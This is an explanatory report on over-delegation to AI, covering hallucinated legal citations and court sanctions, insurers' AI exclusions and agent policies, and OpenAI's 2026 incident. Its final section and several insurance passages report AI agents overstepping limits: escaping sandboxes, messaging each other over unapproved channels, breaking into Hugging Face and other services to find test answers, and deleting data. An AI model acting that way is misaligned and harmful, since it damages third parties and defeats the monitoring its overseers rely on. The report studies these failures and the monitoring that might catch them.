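According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), lawyers in the early cases often said they had not known that a chatbot could invent things, or had mistaken it for a legal database such as Westlaw. Unlike a database, which retrieves existing documents, a language model generates text that is likely to follow what came before. Legal citations have a fixed form, with party names, volume number, court and year, so a model can easily produce one that looks right.

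Models also tend to give an answer even when the right one is missing. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) used 5,314 passages from American court opinions, each citing a case, with five possible descriptions of what that case decided. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the correct description with a similar one from another case and added the option "none of these". Six general-purpose language models still picked a wrong description in 38 to 86 per cent of the altered passages. Most ran at low reasoning settings and might do better with more time, but a lawyer in a hurry may use them similarly.

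AI tools made for lawyers are more reliable than general models, but a lawyer who files their output unread is still over-delegating. In an earlier evaluation that Demir cites, commercial legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 per cent of queries, compared with at least 58 per cent for general models. Those tests used older systems, but Demir also cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall. In April 2026 a lawyer before the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, admitted having used CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI assistant.

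### From small fines to lost cases

The typical penalty is still modest. The legal data company Vaquill AI analysed a copy of Charlotin's database on 12 October 2026 and found 587 American entries involving a lawyer. Of these, 158 recorded a payment of more than a dollar, with a median of $3,000, and 116 recorded a professional sanction. Vaquill AI sells to lawyers who worry about such errors, but anyone can repeat its count from the public file. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, found that most fines in 2026 were still between $1,000 and $5,000. But the heaviest penalties are now far larger than the one Castel imposed.

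| Ruling | Penalty | What the lawyer did after the error |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado, November 2023 | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served | Falsely blamed a legal intern |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204 in total | Deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims they supported |
| *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, New York, February and October 2026 | The client lost by default, and the lawyer owes $38,878 in fees and costs | Filed more false citations while answering for the first |
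| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit, February 2026 | $2,500 | Was not forthcoming with the court |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court | Corrected the brief without disclosing the use of AI |

In *Flycatcher*, 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the lawyer put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. The court entered a default judgment, which punished the client for its lawyer's conduct. This may frighten firms more than a fine would, because a client who loses a case this way has good reason to sue them.

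Judges have used other penalties too. In January 2026 a Pennsylvania judge ordered one lawyer to pay $4,000 to a legal charity and another to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group (Bloomberg Law, *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine*, 2026). In August a Florida appeals court fined a lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 hallucinations and referred him to the bar, which disciplines lawyers (Law360, *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*). The following month a federal judge in Massachusetts removed a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs (Law360, *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*).

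English judges have relied more on professional regulators. In June 2025 the High Court in London considered two cases together, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*, and referred the lawyers to their regulators. It warned that lawyers who cite fake authorities could face contempt proceedings, but it did not start any against these lawyers.

The American rulings in the table, like the penalties against Cruise, punished concealment more heavily than the original mistake. In *Fletcher* and *Lnu*, the judges wrote that candour would probably, or might, have earned a lighter sanction. That gives a lawyer who has already cited a fake case a strong reason to admit it, but a weaker reason to check the next brief.

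Enforcement is also uneven. *Oozing Into the Courts*, from UIC Law Library, reports that the Seventh Circuit tolerated what a dissenting judge called "an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations" in a 2026 bankruptcy dispute. In late July 2026, the Tenth Circuit rebuked a lawyer who had corrected the record only after judges raised the errors at a hearing. Garner, who writes about legal language for the ABA Journal, counts that ruling among several that showed only "muted exasperation".

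### Certificates, bans and refusals

Sanctions punish lawyers after the harm is done, but some judges have also tried to prevent it with standing orders, which apply to every case before them. Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas issued the first at the end of May 2023, after the fake cases in *Mata* had become public but before Castel's ruling. It required lawyers to certify either that no generative AI had drafted any part of a filing or that a person had checked whatever it drafted. On 8 June Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in Illinois, ordered anyone using generative AI to name the tool and explain how they had used it, as Ropes & Gray's *Judges Guide Attorneys on AI Pitfalls With Standing Orders* (2023) describes. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* calls *Mata* the catalyst for several of these orders, which is plausible because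 they closely match the failure in that case.

Few judges followed at first. By February 2024 Law360 had counted 23 such orders among more than 1,600 federal judges, or fewer than 2 per cent (*Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*). There are now many more, though nobody has an exact figure. In June 2026 *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, a list by the law firm Ropes & Gray, had 145 entries that require disclosure or verification, 357 that only advise caution, and five that prohibit AI. The list mixes court rules with rulings in individual cases and covers both state and federal courts, so the 145 entries do not represent 145 courts and cannot be compared directly with the 23 orders of 2024.

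Requirements differ from one courtroom to the next. The Western District of Oklahoma's *Disclosure and Certification Requirements* requires users of generative AI in one federal court to name the tool and certify that they have checked every citation. The Middle District of Florida's *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* requires every filing in Orlando to state whether AI helped to prepare it, even if the answer is no, but notes that no rule prohibits the use of AI. Federal courts in Nebraska and Hawaii have district-wide disclosure rules. The Florida Supreme Court went further in late May 2026 and changed the state's court rules to require filings to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate.

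Other courts decided against a special rule. According to UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court*, the Fifth Circuit proposed a certificate much like Starr's, received mixed comments from lawyers, and dropped the idea in June 2024. Twenty months later, it relied on existing rules to fine the lawyer in *Fletcher*. The Illinois Supreme Court's policy permits AI and advises judges not to require disclosure in pleadings. The policy does not bind them, and several Illinois judges require disclosure anyway. Iain Johnston, a federal judge in Illinois, wrote an order on AI that only told lawyers to obey Rule 11 and other existing rules. eDiscovery Today's *AI Certification* (2023) praised the order's brevity.

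Fuentes withdrew his order after almost a year because he found it unnecessary and slightly burdensome. This is a clear case of relaxation, and the order narrowly failed the twelve-month test. He withdrew it publicly, unlike a company that quietly drops an internal check, and lawyers in his court were still bound by Rule 11.

Few of these measures limit AI autonomy. Michael Newman, a federal judge in Ohio, did ban the use of AI in filings in July 2023, according to LMICK's *State and Federal Court Orders Regarding AI Usage*, and Judge Sharon Coleman in Illinois prohibits its use for drafting memoranda. Most other orders let a lawyer have a chatbot research and write an entire brief, as long as a person checks the result and, in some courts, certifies the check. Rule 11 already required that check, so a certificate mainly reminds lawyers to do it.

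A certification requirement could still discourage lawyers from using AI. Two federal judges in California advise lawyers to keep every prompt they use in case it becomes relevant. Maura Grossman, a law professor, told Law360 that lawyers facing such requirements are "more likely to say, 'Just don't use it'". Senior partners may well say the same if they must personally certify what a junior colleague's software produced.

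### How many cases there have been

Charlotin's database is the main source for incident counts. He includes a decision if the court discussed AI use in more than a passing reference and found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. He also includes some decisions in which AI use remained unconfirmed, and describes this choice as a judgement call. An entry may record only a warning, and he does not try to count the fakes that nobody noticed.

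His worldwide total was 116 in May 2025 (Willison, 2025). It reached 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, of which 1,492 were American. Demir, using a slightly later count of 2,203, dates 1,264 of them to 2026. Courts also report real authorities cited for things they do not support. This happened in 933 of the matters, and a clerk cannot discover it just by searching for the case.

| Year | American entries involving a lawyer |
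|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 10 October | 361 |

If the pace of roughly the first nine months continues, 2026 will end with about 465 American entries involving a lawyer, a little over twice the 2025 figure. That would be slower growth than in 2025, when the number rose almost fifteenfold. The 2026 figure may rise as Charlotin finds older decisions.

The two main American legal databases provide a rough check on Charlotin's count, which stood at 1,058 American cases on 5 June 2026. By that date Lexis had attached a warning about suspect citations to 889 decisions and Westlaw to 797, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The three lists use different criteria and overlap heavily, but their totals are similar in scale. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) gives more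 than 1,500 American cases in the same week, which is probably the worldwide total mislabeled as American.

A smaller British list, Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached its hundredth entry in October. Lee, a barrister, knew of two or three cases in February 2025 and had expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now. He stresses that some entries are only suspected or disputed.

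### Cases against use

Judging whether lawyers have become more careless requires knowing how many filings they now prepare with AI. The closest measure is the share of text that detection software flags as AI-generated. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit), this share rose from about 1 per cent in 2023 to about 18 per cent in 2026.

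If that measure is roughly right, AI drafting grew about eighteenfold. Over the same period, entries involving American lawyers grew from 4 a year to a pace of about 465 a year, roughly 116-fold. Recorded cases would then have grown about six times as much as AI drafting, so greater use alone would not explain the rise.

The estimate is weak in both its numerator and its denominator. With only four cases in 2023, one more or fewer would change the ratio considerably. Some of the 1 per cent in 2023 may have been false alarms, in which case use grew faster than the figures suggest. The sample covers complaints, while invented cases turn up mostly in motions and briefs, where lawyers argue points of law. It also doesn't separate lawyers from people representing themselves. Most importantly, the numerator counts only fakes that a court noticed and wrote about. The numbers can support the claim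 that courts are dealing with many more fake citations, but not that an AI-assisted brief is now more likely to contain one.

### Four explanations for the rise

Better detection could account for much of the gap. In early 2023 few judges had reason to suspect that a cited case might not exist. Now opposing lawyers search for fakes because finding one can win them their costs, and Charlotin has built software to check references. His database has become well known enough for courts to cite it, and he invites readers to send him cases he has missed. Each of these changes would raise the count even if lawyers' habits had stayed the same. UNC Law Library notes that the decisions it reviewed show only people who got caught in cases where the court reported it.

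Litigants without lawyers make up 885 of the 1,492 American entries, or 59 per cent, and about 64 per cent of Lee's British ones. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) explains that they often cannot afford a legal database and may not know that a chatbot can invent cases. AI may also lead them to cite more, which creates more chances of a false citation. *The New Pro Se* (2026) compares complaints that people without lawyers wrote without a court form. Those that software flagged as AI-written had a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, against 4.4 in the others from the same period. A judge can fine these litigants or dismiss their cases, but cannot suspend them from a profession, and harsh treatment may keep people whom AI really helps out of court. The Eastern District of Texas' *Standing Order on Disclosure and Certification Requirements* calls AI helpful to these litigants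 but requires them to check what it writes.

They cannot be the whole explanation, because cases involving lawyers have multiplied too. Rodriguez (2026), in a Berkeley law journal, argues that *Mata* was supposed to deter other lawyers and evidently did not. Willison had hoped that the publicity would "inoculate a lot of lawyers", but by 2025 he called that assumption naive. In February 2025 a federal court in Indiana concluded, in a case against the company HoosierVac, that earlier, lighter sanctions had not been enough to stop the practice.

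A small fine might not persuade lawyers to check their citations. Suppose that checking every citation in a brief takes two hours, worth $600 to the lawyer, and that an unchecked brief has a one in fifty chance of leading to a $3,000 fine. The expected fine is $60, a tenth of the cost of checking. These figures are invented, and they leave out suspension, lost clients and public embarrassment, which many lawyers would fear more. A lawyer who trusts the tool does not make this calculation because he sees no risk, so a bigger fine helps only if he hears about it and recognises his own habits in the case.

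Some people persist even after a court has punished them. In a New York lawsuit brought by LiveVideo, a magistrate judge noticed in August 2025 that a brief contained a leftover chatbot line offering "a revised and more coherent version of the text". The next month a judge imposed a financial penalty, referred the company's lawyer for discipline and restricted further filings. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* recounts that LiveVideo kept filing motions that cited non-existent cases, and that its April 2026 brief opposing new sanctions cited more of them. The lawyer had let other people file under his name. The case shows that sanctions can fail to stop a determined offender, but it doesn't show how sanctions affected the much larger number of lawyers who may have read about *Mata* and started checking their citations, since a database of failures doesn't include them.

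### Whether the rules change conduct

Nobody appears to have published a study that tests whether sanctions or disclosure orders reduce fake citations. Legalytics' *After the Hallucination* reviewed 100 recent cases from Charlotin's database, but it examined how courts responded after an error was discovered. Practising lawyers disagree about rules that apply at the time of filing. Yeary (2026), on a drug and medical device litigation blog, calls modest fines "wholly insufficient" and welcomes the move towards such rules. In the National Law Review, Ryan Walter considers these rules useless as well, because a lawyer who recklessly ignores Rule 11 will also ignore a certificate. He cites the national totals as evidence that disclosure requirements do not work.

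Walter's reasoning about reckless lawyers is sound, but the totals do not establish his conclusion because they combine courts with and without disclosure orders, and most federal judges probably have none. A certificate could also help a careless lawyer who had not thought about the risk. Many federal courts assign cases to judges largely at random, so a researcher could run a better test by comparing how often fake citations appear before judges with and without an order in the same courthouse. The researcher could use software to check every brief, so that the result does not depend on who got caught.

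Walter proposes moving the check from lawyers to the court's electronic filing system. Filers would attach a copy of each case they cite, and the system would reject any brief with a citation that had no matching copy. An invented case has no text to attach, although a user could have a chatbot write one, as Mata's lawyers did. The system would also miss real cases cited for things they do not say, unless somebody read the attachments. AI could still write the whole brief, so this would be a containment fix.

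The best-documented success so far is a containment fix of this kind. Castel attached one of ChatGPT's invented opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his *Mata* ruling as an example, with a watermark telling readers not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis at first reproduced its full text, with links to other fake cases. Within days both had replaced the text with an image, and they now put warnings on rulings that discuss suspect citations and don't link those citations. By June 2026 other courts had cited *Mata* more than 260 times, but only one had cited *Varghese*, in a ruling that disciplined a lawyer for using fake cases.

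## Insurers: exclusions and conditions for AI losses

A law firm whose client loses a case over invented citations will probably turn to its malpractice insurer. The insurer can refuse to pay if the policy contains a clause written by the American insurer Hamilton Select. The clause excludes claims "in any way involving" the firm's use of generative AI, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. Other policies are unlikely to help, since general business cover excludes professional services and cyber cover usually requires a security breach. The partners would have to compensate the client themselves. They might well ban chatbots immediately, but they might also keep using them despite the risk.

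### Refusing, pricing and requiring

An insurer can refuse to cover AI losses, charge more for riskier uses, or require safeguards before it will provide cover. Refusal leaves the loss with the customer. It limits autonomy only if the customer responds by giving AI less freedom, or if a client or lender insists on insurance that the customer can no longer buy. A required safeguard limits autonomy directly only if it is something like an approval gate. Tested backups would contain the damage without limiting what the AI can do.

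Insurance prices based on risk discourage autonomy mainly where errors are expensive. Suppose a company's payment agent has a one in 50 chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, an expected loss of $20,000. Having a person approve large payments would cut the chance to one in 200 and the expected loss to $5,000, but would take $40,000 of staff time a year. An insurer that charged exactly the expected loss would offer a $15,000 discount for the approval step, and the company would sensibly turn it down. If the possible loss were $5 million, the discount would be $75,000, more than the cost of the staff time.

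The insurer also has to know both probabilities, which is difficult with agents. James Li, an actuary, cites an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory. It was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why, because it left few records and the same agent may behave differently each time.

### What the exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, writes the standard wording that most American commercial insurers use. In July 2025 it published optional clauses on generative AI, for use from January 2026. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2025), they exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI, which ISO defines as any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. Several insurers have written their own clauses.

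| Exclusion | Policies it amends | Claims it removes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO form CG 40 47 | General liability | Injury, property damage and advertising harm, such as defamation, from generative AI |
| ISO form CG 40 48 | General liability | Advertising and similar personal harm only |
| ISO form CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Injury and property damage from generative AI |
| W. R. Berkley | Directors' liability, professional errors, fiduciary | Any use, deployment or development of AI, by anyone |
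| Hamilton Select | Professional liability | Any use of generative AI by the insured |
| Philadelphia Insurance | Technology errors and cyber | Content made for others with generative AI |

W. R. Berkley's clause is the broadest, excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", not just generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) adds that the clause also excludes claims over the customer's own AI policies and procedures. AIG and Great American have also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI. AI Central's newsletter article *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator that claims would probably increase, but that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately.

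None of these clauses distinguishes between supervised and unsupervised AI. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes describes a builder who uses AI for one cost estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply. Checking the estimate might prevent an error, but it would not restore the cover. The only sure way to stay insured is to avoid generative AI altogether, so the clauses give a company no reason to prefer an agent that asks permission over one that does not.

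Human supervision may improve the chance of cover more under older policies, because they were written for human mistakes. National Law Review gives the example of an AI tool that invents a line in a doctor's notes, and the patient then dies of a misdiagnosis. If the doctor read the notes and missed the error, this is an ordinary malpractice claim. If the notes filled in a prescription order without anyone reading them, cover is much less certain. Hamilton Select's clause could exclude both claims.

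Harm did influence the exclusions, but mostly a different kind from the deletions at Replit and PocketOS. Insurers cited lawsuits over false AI output, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI search summary falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued it. ISO released its forms in the same month as the Replit deletion, so the drafting almost certainly began earlier. The forms would also have made little difference to PocketOS, because ISO's standard liability policy does not treat electronic data as property that can be damaged.

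### Filed, approved and used

Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, searched state filings up to 31 July 2026 and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. Every state except Minnesota had at least one, Rosanes reports, and monthly filings peaked at 413 in February. Each record covers one state, so a single insurer filing nationwide can account for dozens.

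Seven insurers made over 60 per cent of the generative AI filings between January and 21 April 2026, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone made almost 28 per cent. These figures come from an analysis of filed forms that the Big "I", an association of independent insurance agents, summarised in *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*.

According to the same analysis, regulators had approved just over 41 per cent of filings and rejected fewer than 1 per cent, which suggests that most of the rest were still pending. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* gives an approval rate of over 80 per cent, but only for requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers.

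An insurer with an approved exclusion may never attach it to a policy. The Big "I" calls such forms a "back-pocket tool" that underwriters can apply to riskier customers. Joe Lam, who helped write ISO's clauses at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Insurers can also drop an exclusion at renewal, and might do so if a competitor makes a more generous offer. The filings are therefore poor evidence of how many businesses have lost cover, though they are good evidence that insurers want the option to exclude AI losses.

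Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP supplies insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, says that many businesses have lost protection without realising it, often without notice (Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). A company that believes it is still covered has no reason to become more careful. It would learn of the exclusion when it made a claim, after the harm had occurred.

### Cover written for AI agents

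Other insurers sell policies made for AI, and some inspect the system first. Armilla, whose cover is backed by the Lloyd's of London market, tests a model for vulnerabilities and assesses whether the customer manages risk in line with international standards. It turns down anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). In January 2026 Armilla raised its maximum cover to $25 million per organisation and extended its cover for autonomous agents (Armilla AI, 2026). Phil Dawson, its head of AI policy, told Newsmax that the point of advanced AI is "to substantially replace human assistance and oversight in decisions". An insurer with that view is unlikely to require human approval of every step.

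The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that launched publicly in 2025, has written its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. According to ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate and contributes to the standard, AIUC-1 has 51 requirements in six groups, and its controls vary with what each agent can do. Assessors run thousands of simulated attacks on each agent. Certified agents are eligible for insurance against errors such as giving a customer wrong information.

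In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, AIUC proposes a written conclusion before a risky deployment. It would identify the system and its operating conditions, the tests and their limitations, the remaining risks, the person accountable for the decision, and the changes that would require a new assessment. The advice is for financial institutions and is not a list of AIUC's own insurance terms. If insurers adopted it, a company would need a new assessment before giving an agent wider powers than it was tested with. That would slow the gradual loosening that Anthropic observed among users of its coding agent.

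Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, covers both companies that build models and companies that use them. Its head of AI insurance, Michael von Gablenz, told Newsmax that no technical measure can completely prevent a model from making errors. PYMNTS reports that limits in the specialist market range from $2 million to $50 million, and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. These ranges don't show which premium buys which limit, so they can't be used to work out how much more a company pays to insure a less supervised agent.

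The startup Testudo planned to insure companies that use other firms' generative AI without subjecting them to "invasive, time-consuming audits", according to the Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That policy would move the loss to the insurer without changing the customer's AI.

The policy most relevant to AI autonomy comes from Cowbell, a cyber insurer, which announced it in November 2026 for small and medium-sized American businesses. It covers cases where an agent exceeds its authorised scope or acts without required approval, according to *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026). National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that the policy also covers misdirected payments and runaway usage charges, and that it starts on 1 January 2027.

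Cowbell's policy wording covers losses from a missed approval, whereas a stricter insurer would refuse the claim. This may encourage a business to write down what its agent is allowed to do, since it would otherwise be hard to show that the agent had exceeded its permissions. But the cover also makes a weak approval process less costly to the business, so how Cowbell checks an applicant's controls will matter more than the list of events it covers.

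### After the agent attacks of 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies, including Hugging Face. Reuters then interviewed analysts and executives at large insurers for a report that Claims Journal carried as *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Most cyber insurers were clarifying how their existing wording applied to AI, and few were adding exclusions. QBE said it would continue to cover conventional cyber losses caused by AI. In September, Beazley added what it called a "clarifying endorsement" on AI-related attacks to its cyber policy, according to Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026).

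Insurers thus responded to the attacks mainly by confirming that victims were covered. This makes commercial sense, because a cyber policy that excluded attacks by AI would soon be of little use. The law firm Stewarts reports in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that exclusions affecting a victim like Hugging Face are not yet common, and it expects brokers and customers to resist them fiercely.

Stewarts considers the company running the rogue agent to be in a weaker position. Its own cyber policy may not cover an attack on somebody else, and its cover for professional errors generally requires a claimant to allege that it did something wrong. Proving that the agent went out of control is probably not enough to show this, unless the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or contain it. Operators therefore still have reason to take precautions, though more because of liability law than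 because of their insurers.

A company may not be covered when its own agent damages its systems. Cyber policies usually assume that an unauthorised person got in, whereas the PocketOS agent used a valid access token. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) argues that a payment becomes less likely as a company moves from AI that writes text to AI that makes changes itself. Cyber policies that do mention AI may also cap AI claims, so that a $5 million policy pays only $500,000. These gaps unintentionally penalise companies that give AI more autonomy, but only customers who read the wording closely will notice.

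Some insurers are discussing exclusions aimed more directly at agents. Claims Journal describes one for cases where an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision on its own, which some insurers may not regard as a cyber event. Another would exclude losses from a failure in one model that hits many customers at once. Aon's Kevin Kalinich had told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company but not thousands of claims from a single faulty model.

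Another proposal is for insurers to ask customers how closely people supervise their AI. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script*, a legal commentary on the Hugging Face attack, reports that insurers are beginning to distinguish AI under meaningful human oversight from systems that run with little or none. It recommends asking whether a named person is accountable for each system and what stops an agent from reaching data outside its task. It expects companies with poor answers to face higher premiums or narrower cover. If insurers do this consistently, approval gates will affect what companies pay for insurance, but so far this is mostly advice to insurers rather than a record of what they charge.

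No insurer or customer appears to have disclosed a claim, paid or refused, over any of the agent incidents. Claims are usually private, and there may have been little to claim because the attacks by the AI companies' agents caused no reported damage. No leading court case had tested the new exclusions by July 2026, according to Insurance Journal. Courts tend to interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer, so a definition broad enough to include predictive text could fail if a customer challenges it.

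### What happened after ransomware

Ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is a useful comparison because insurers had to pay for the losses. Fitch Ratings calculated that American insurers' claims and legal costs on stand-alone cyber policies reached 73 per cent of premiums in 2020, up from an average of 42 per cent over the previous five years. Insurers then raised prices, and the broker Marsh found that American cyber cover cost 130 per cent more in the last quarter of 2021 than a year earlier.

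They also became stricter about security, especially multi-factor login, which requires a code or device as well as a password. In 2022 Travelers asked a court to cancel a policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics company hit by ransomware. The company had stated that it used multi-factor login, but according to Travelers it did so only for its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Travelers treated the missing control as a reason not to pay, whereas Cowbell offers to pay when an approval is missing.

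Customers did respond to insurers' demands. In a 2022 survey by the security company Sophos, 97 per cent of organisations with cyber insurance said they had changed their defences to improve their insurance position. Sophos sells such defences, and its figure includes changes as small as more staff training, so it doesn't show how many adopted multi-factor login. Among British businesses generally, the share requiring multi-factor login rose only from about 37 per cent in 2023 to about 40 per cent in 2025, according to the government's annual survey of cyber security breaches. Many of those businesses had no cyber insurance, so insurers' demands may have changed their customers' defences without affecting many other businesses.

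By mid-2024, prices had fallen about 15 per cent from their 2022 peak, according to the broker Howden, which gave better security among customers as a reason. Lower prices give insurers a motive to relax their demands, because customers who dislike the questions can more easily find another insurer. But insurers do not publish how many applicants they accept without multi-factor login, so it is unclear from prices alone whether they relaxed that requirement or kept it and charged less because it worked.

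AI is harder for insurers to influence. Multi-factor login is cheap, and an insurer can check whether a company has it. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026 and found that no standard cyber control would have prevented or substantially reduced the harm in 329 of them (92 per cent). In the other 28, existing controls would have helped only partly. Kenneally told Hinton that these controls can establish who is logged in, but not whether an authorised AI decision is correct or within the system's authority.

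Her company would benefit if insurers abandoned the old checklist, and she categorized the incidents herself. Publicly reported incidents also include many fake images and false statements, which no login check could stop, so the share might be lower for coding agents. For instance, PocketOS might have kept its data if its access token had carried narrower permissions. Even so, an insurer that wants to limit AI errors will need requirements that are not yet in its cyber questionnaire.

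### Insurance as private regulation

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can act as regulators. Insurers pay for accidents, so they have good reason to counter moral hazard, the carelessness that insurance is often thought to encourage because somebody else will pay. They can set prices by risk, inspect customers, write safety conditions into contracts and investigate claims. They may also know more about particular risks than a government agency does, and competition pushes them to use that knowledge.

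Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, reply in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers seldom do this well. An insurer can often raise the premium instead of reducing the danger. Research on preventing losses is expensive, and competitors can copy the results. Strict conditions can also drive customers to less demanding insurers.

Ransomware gives some support to both accounts. For two or three years insurers had heavy losses, detailed claims and enough market power to make demands, and many customers improved their security, as Ben-Shahar and Logue expect. Insurers had asked for much less before the losses, which also fits the reactive brake view. The slow adoption among British businesses in general suggests that such pressure has limited reach when most companies can do without the insurance.

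The AI insurance market so far looks more like the one Abraham and Schwarcz describe. Large insurers have mostly sought permission to exclude AI, which requires no knowledge of how to make it safer. Testudo planned to compete by not requiring customers to undergo an audit. Armilla and AIUC are exceptions because they test systems before insuring them, but they are much smaller than the companies filing exclusions. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, urges insurers to reward good practice instead of excluding AI, which implies that insurers are not already doing so.

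Neither theory emphasises that insurers also profit from AI use. A company that gives its agents no autonomy has little need for agent insurance. According to Fortune (2025), AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist presents insurance as a third way between government rules and voluntary promises, and the company also pitches it as a reason for businesses to adopt AI sooner. ElevenLabs tells customers that certification and the insurance it makes possible give them confidence to use agents in "mission-critical workflows". Certification may be a sensible reason to give an agent more freedom if the tests are good, but the insurers most willing to inspect AI have a commercial interest in people delegating more to it.

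## OpenAI: training pauses after its agents attacked Hugging Face

Insurers responded to the agent attacks of summer 2026 mainly by confirming that victims were covered. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced a harder decision because its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. It paused some of its work without being ordered to, and over the next four months it paused and restarted several more times. OpenAI alone decided what each restart required, so the case tests whether a developer will keep a limit on its AI when nobody can force it to.

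In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet, but they got online and exchanged messages through channels OpenAI had not approved. From 11 July they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model drove most of the activity, and the agents were mainly trying to cheat by finding the test's answers. They obtained limited private data and credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services, which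 OpenAI did not name. METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research published a separate investigation of the agents' behaviour. According to a later complaint by the state of California, summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

### Why this was over-delegation

OpenAI let the agents work unsupervised for days on very difficult tasks, but it never gave them permission to enter Hugging Face's servers. The company relied on the sandbox to make supervision unnecessary. As with coding agents that run on a vendor's servers, this works only as long as the isolation holds.

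OpenAI had grounds for switching off some safeguards, because it runs these tests to learn what a model can do and would learn little from a model that refuses to attack anything. But this does not explain the lack of monitoring, since software can read an agent's reasoning and raise an alarm without making the agent less capable. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents this way, but not these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation using what it had learned from the attack.

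OpenAI also had warnings before the attack, including evidence that its isolation leaked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that some training runs had rewarded models for exploiting weaknesses in their environment, which can teach them to do it again. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages and gaining internet access they were not meant to have. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team opened an incident, closed the known gaps and let the unmonitored tests resume. The people leading that response did not realise that the agents were cooperating.

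The test itself made the problem worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the attack. The agents seldom gave up on a task, even when it looked impossible. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help then, which would address the cause of the behaviour more directly than a stronger sandbox.

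### The stops and restarts

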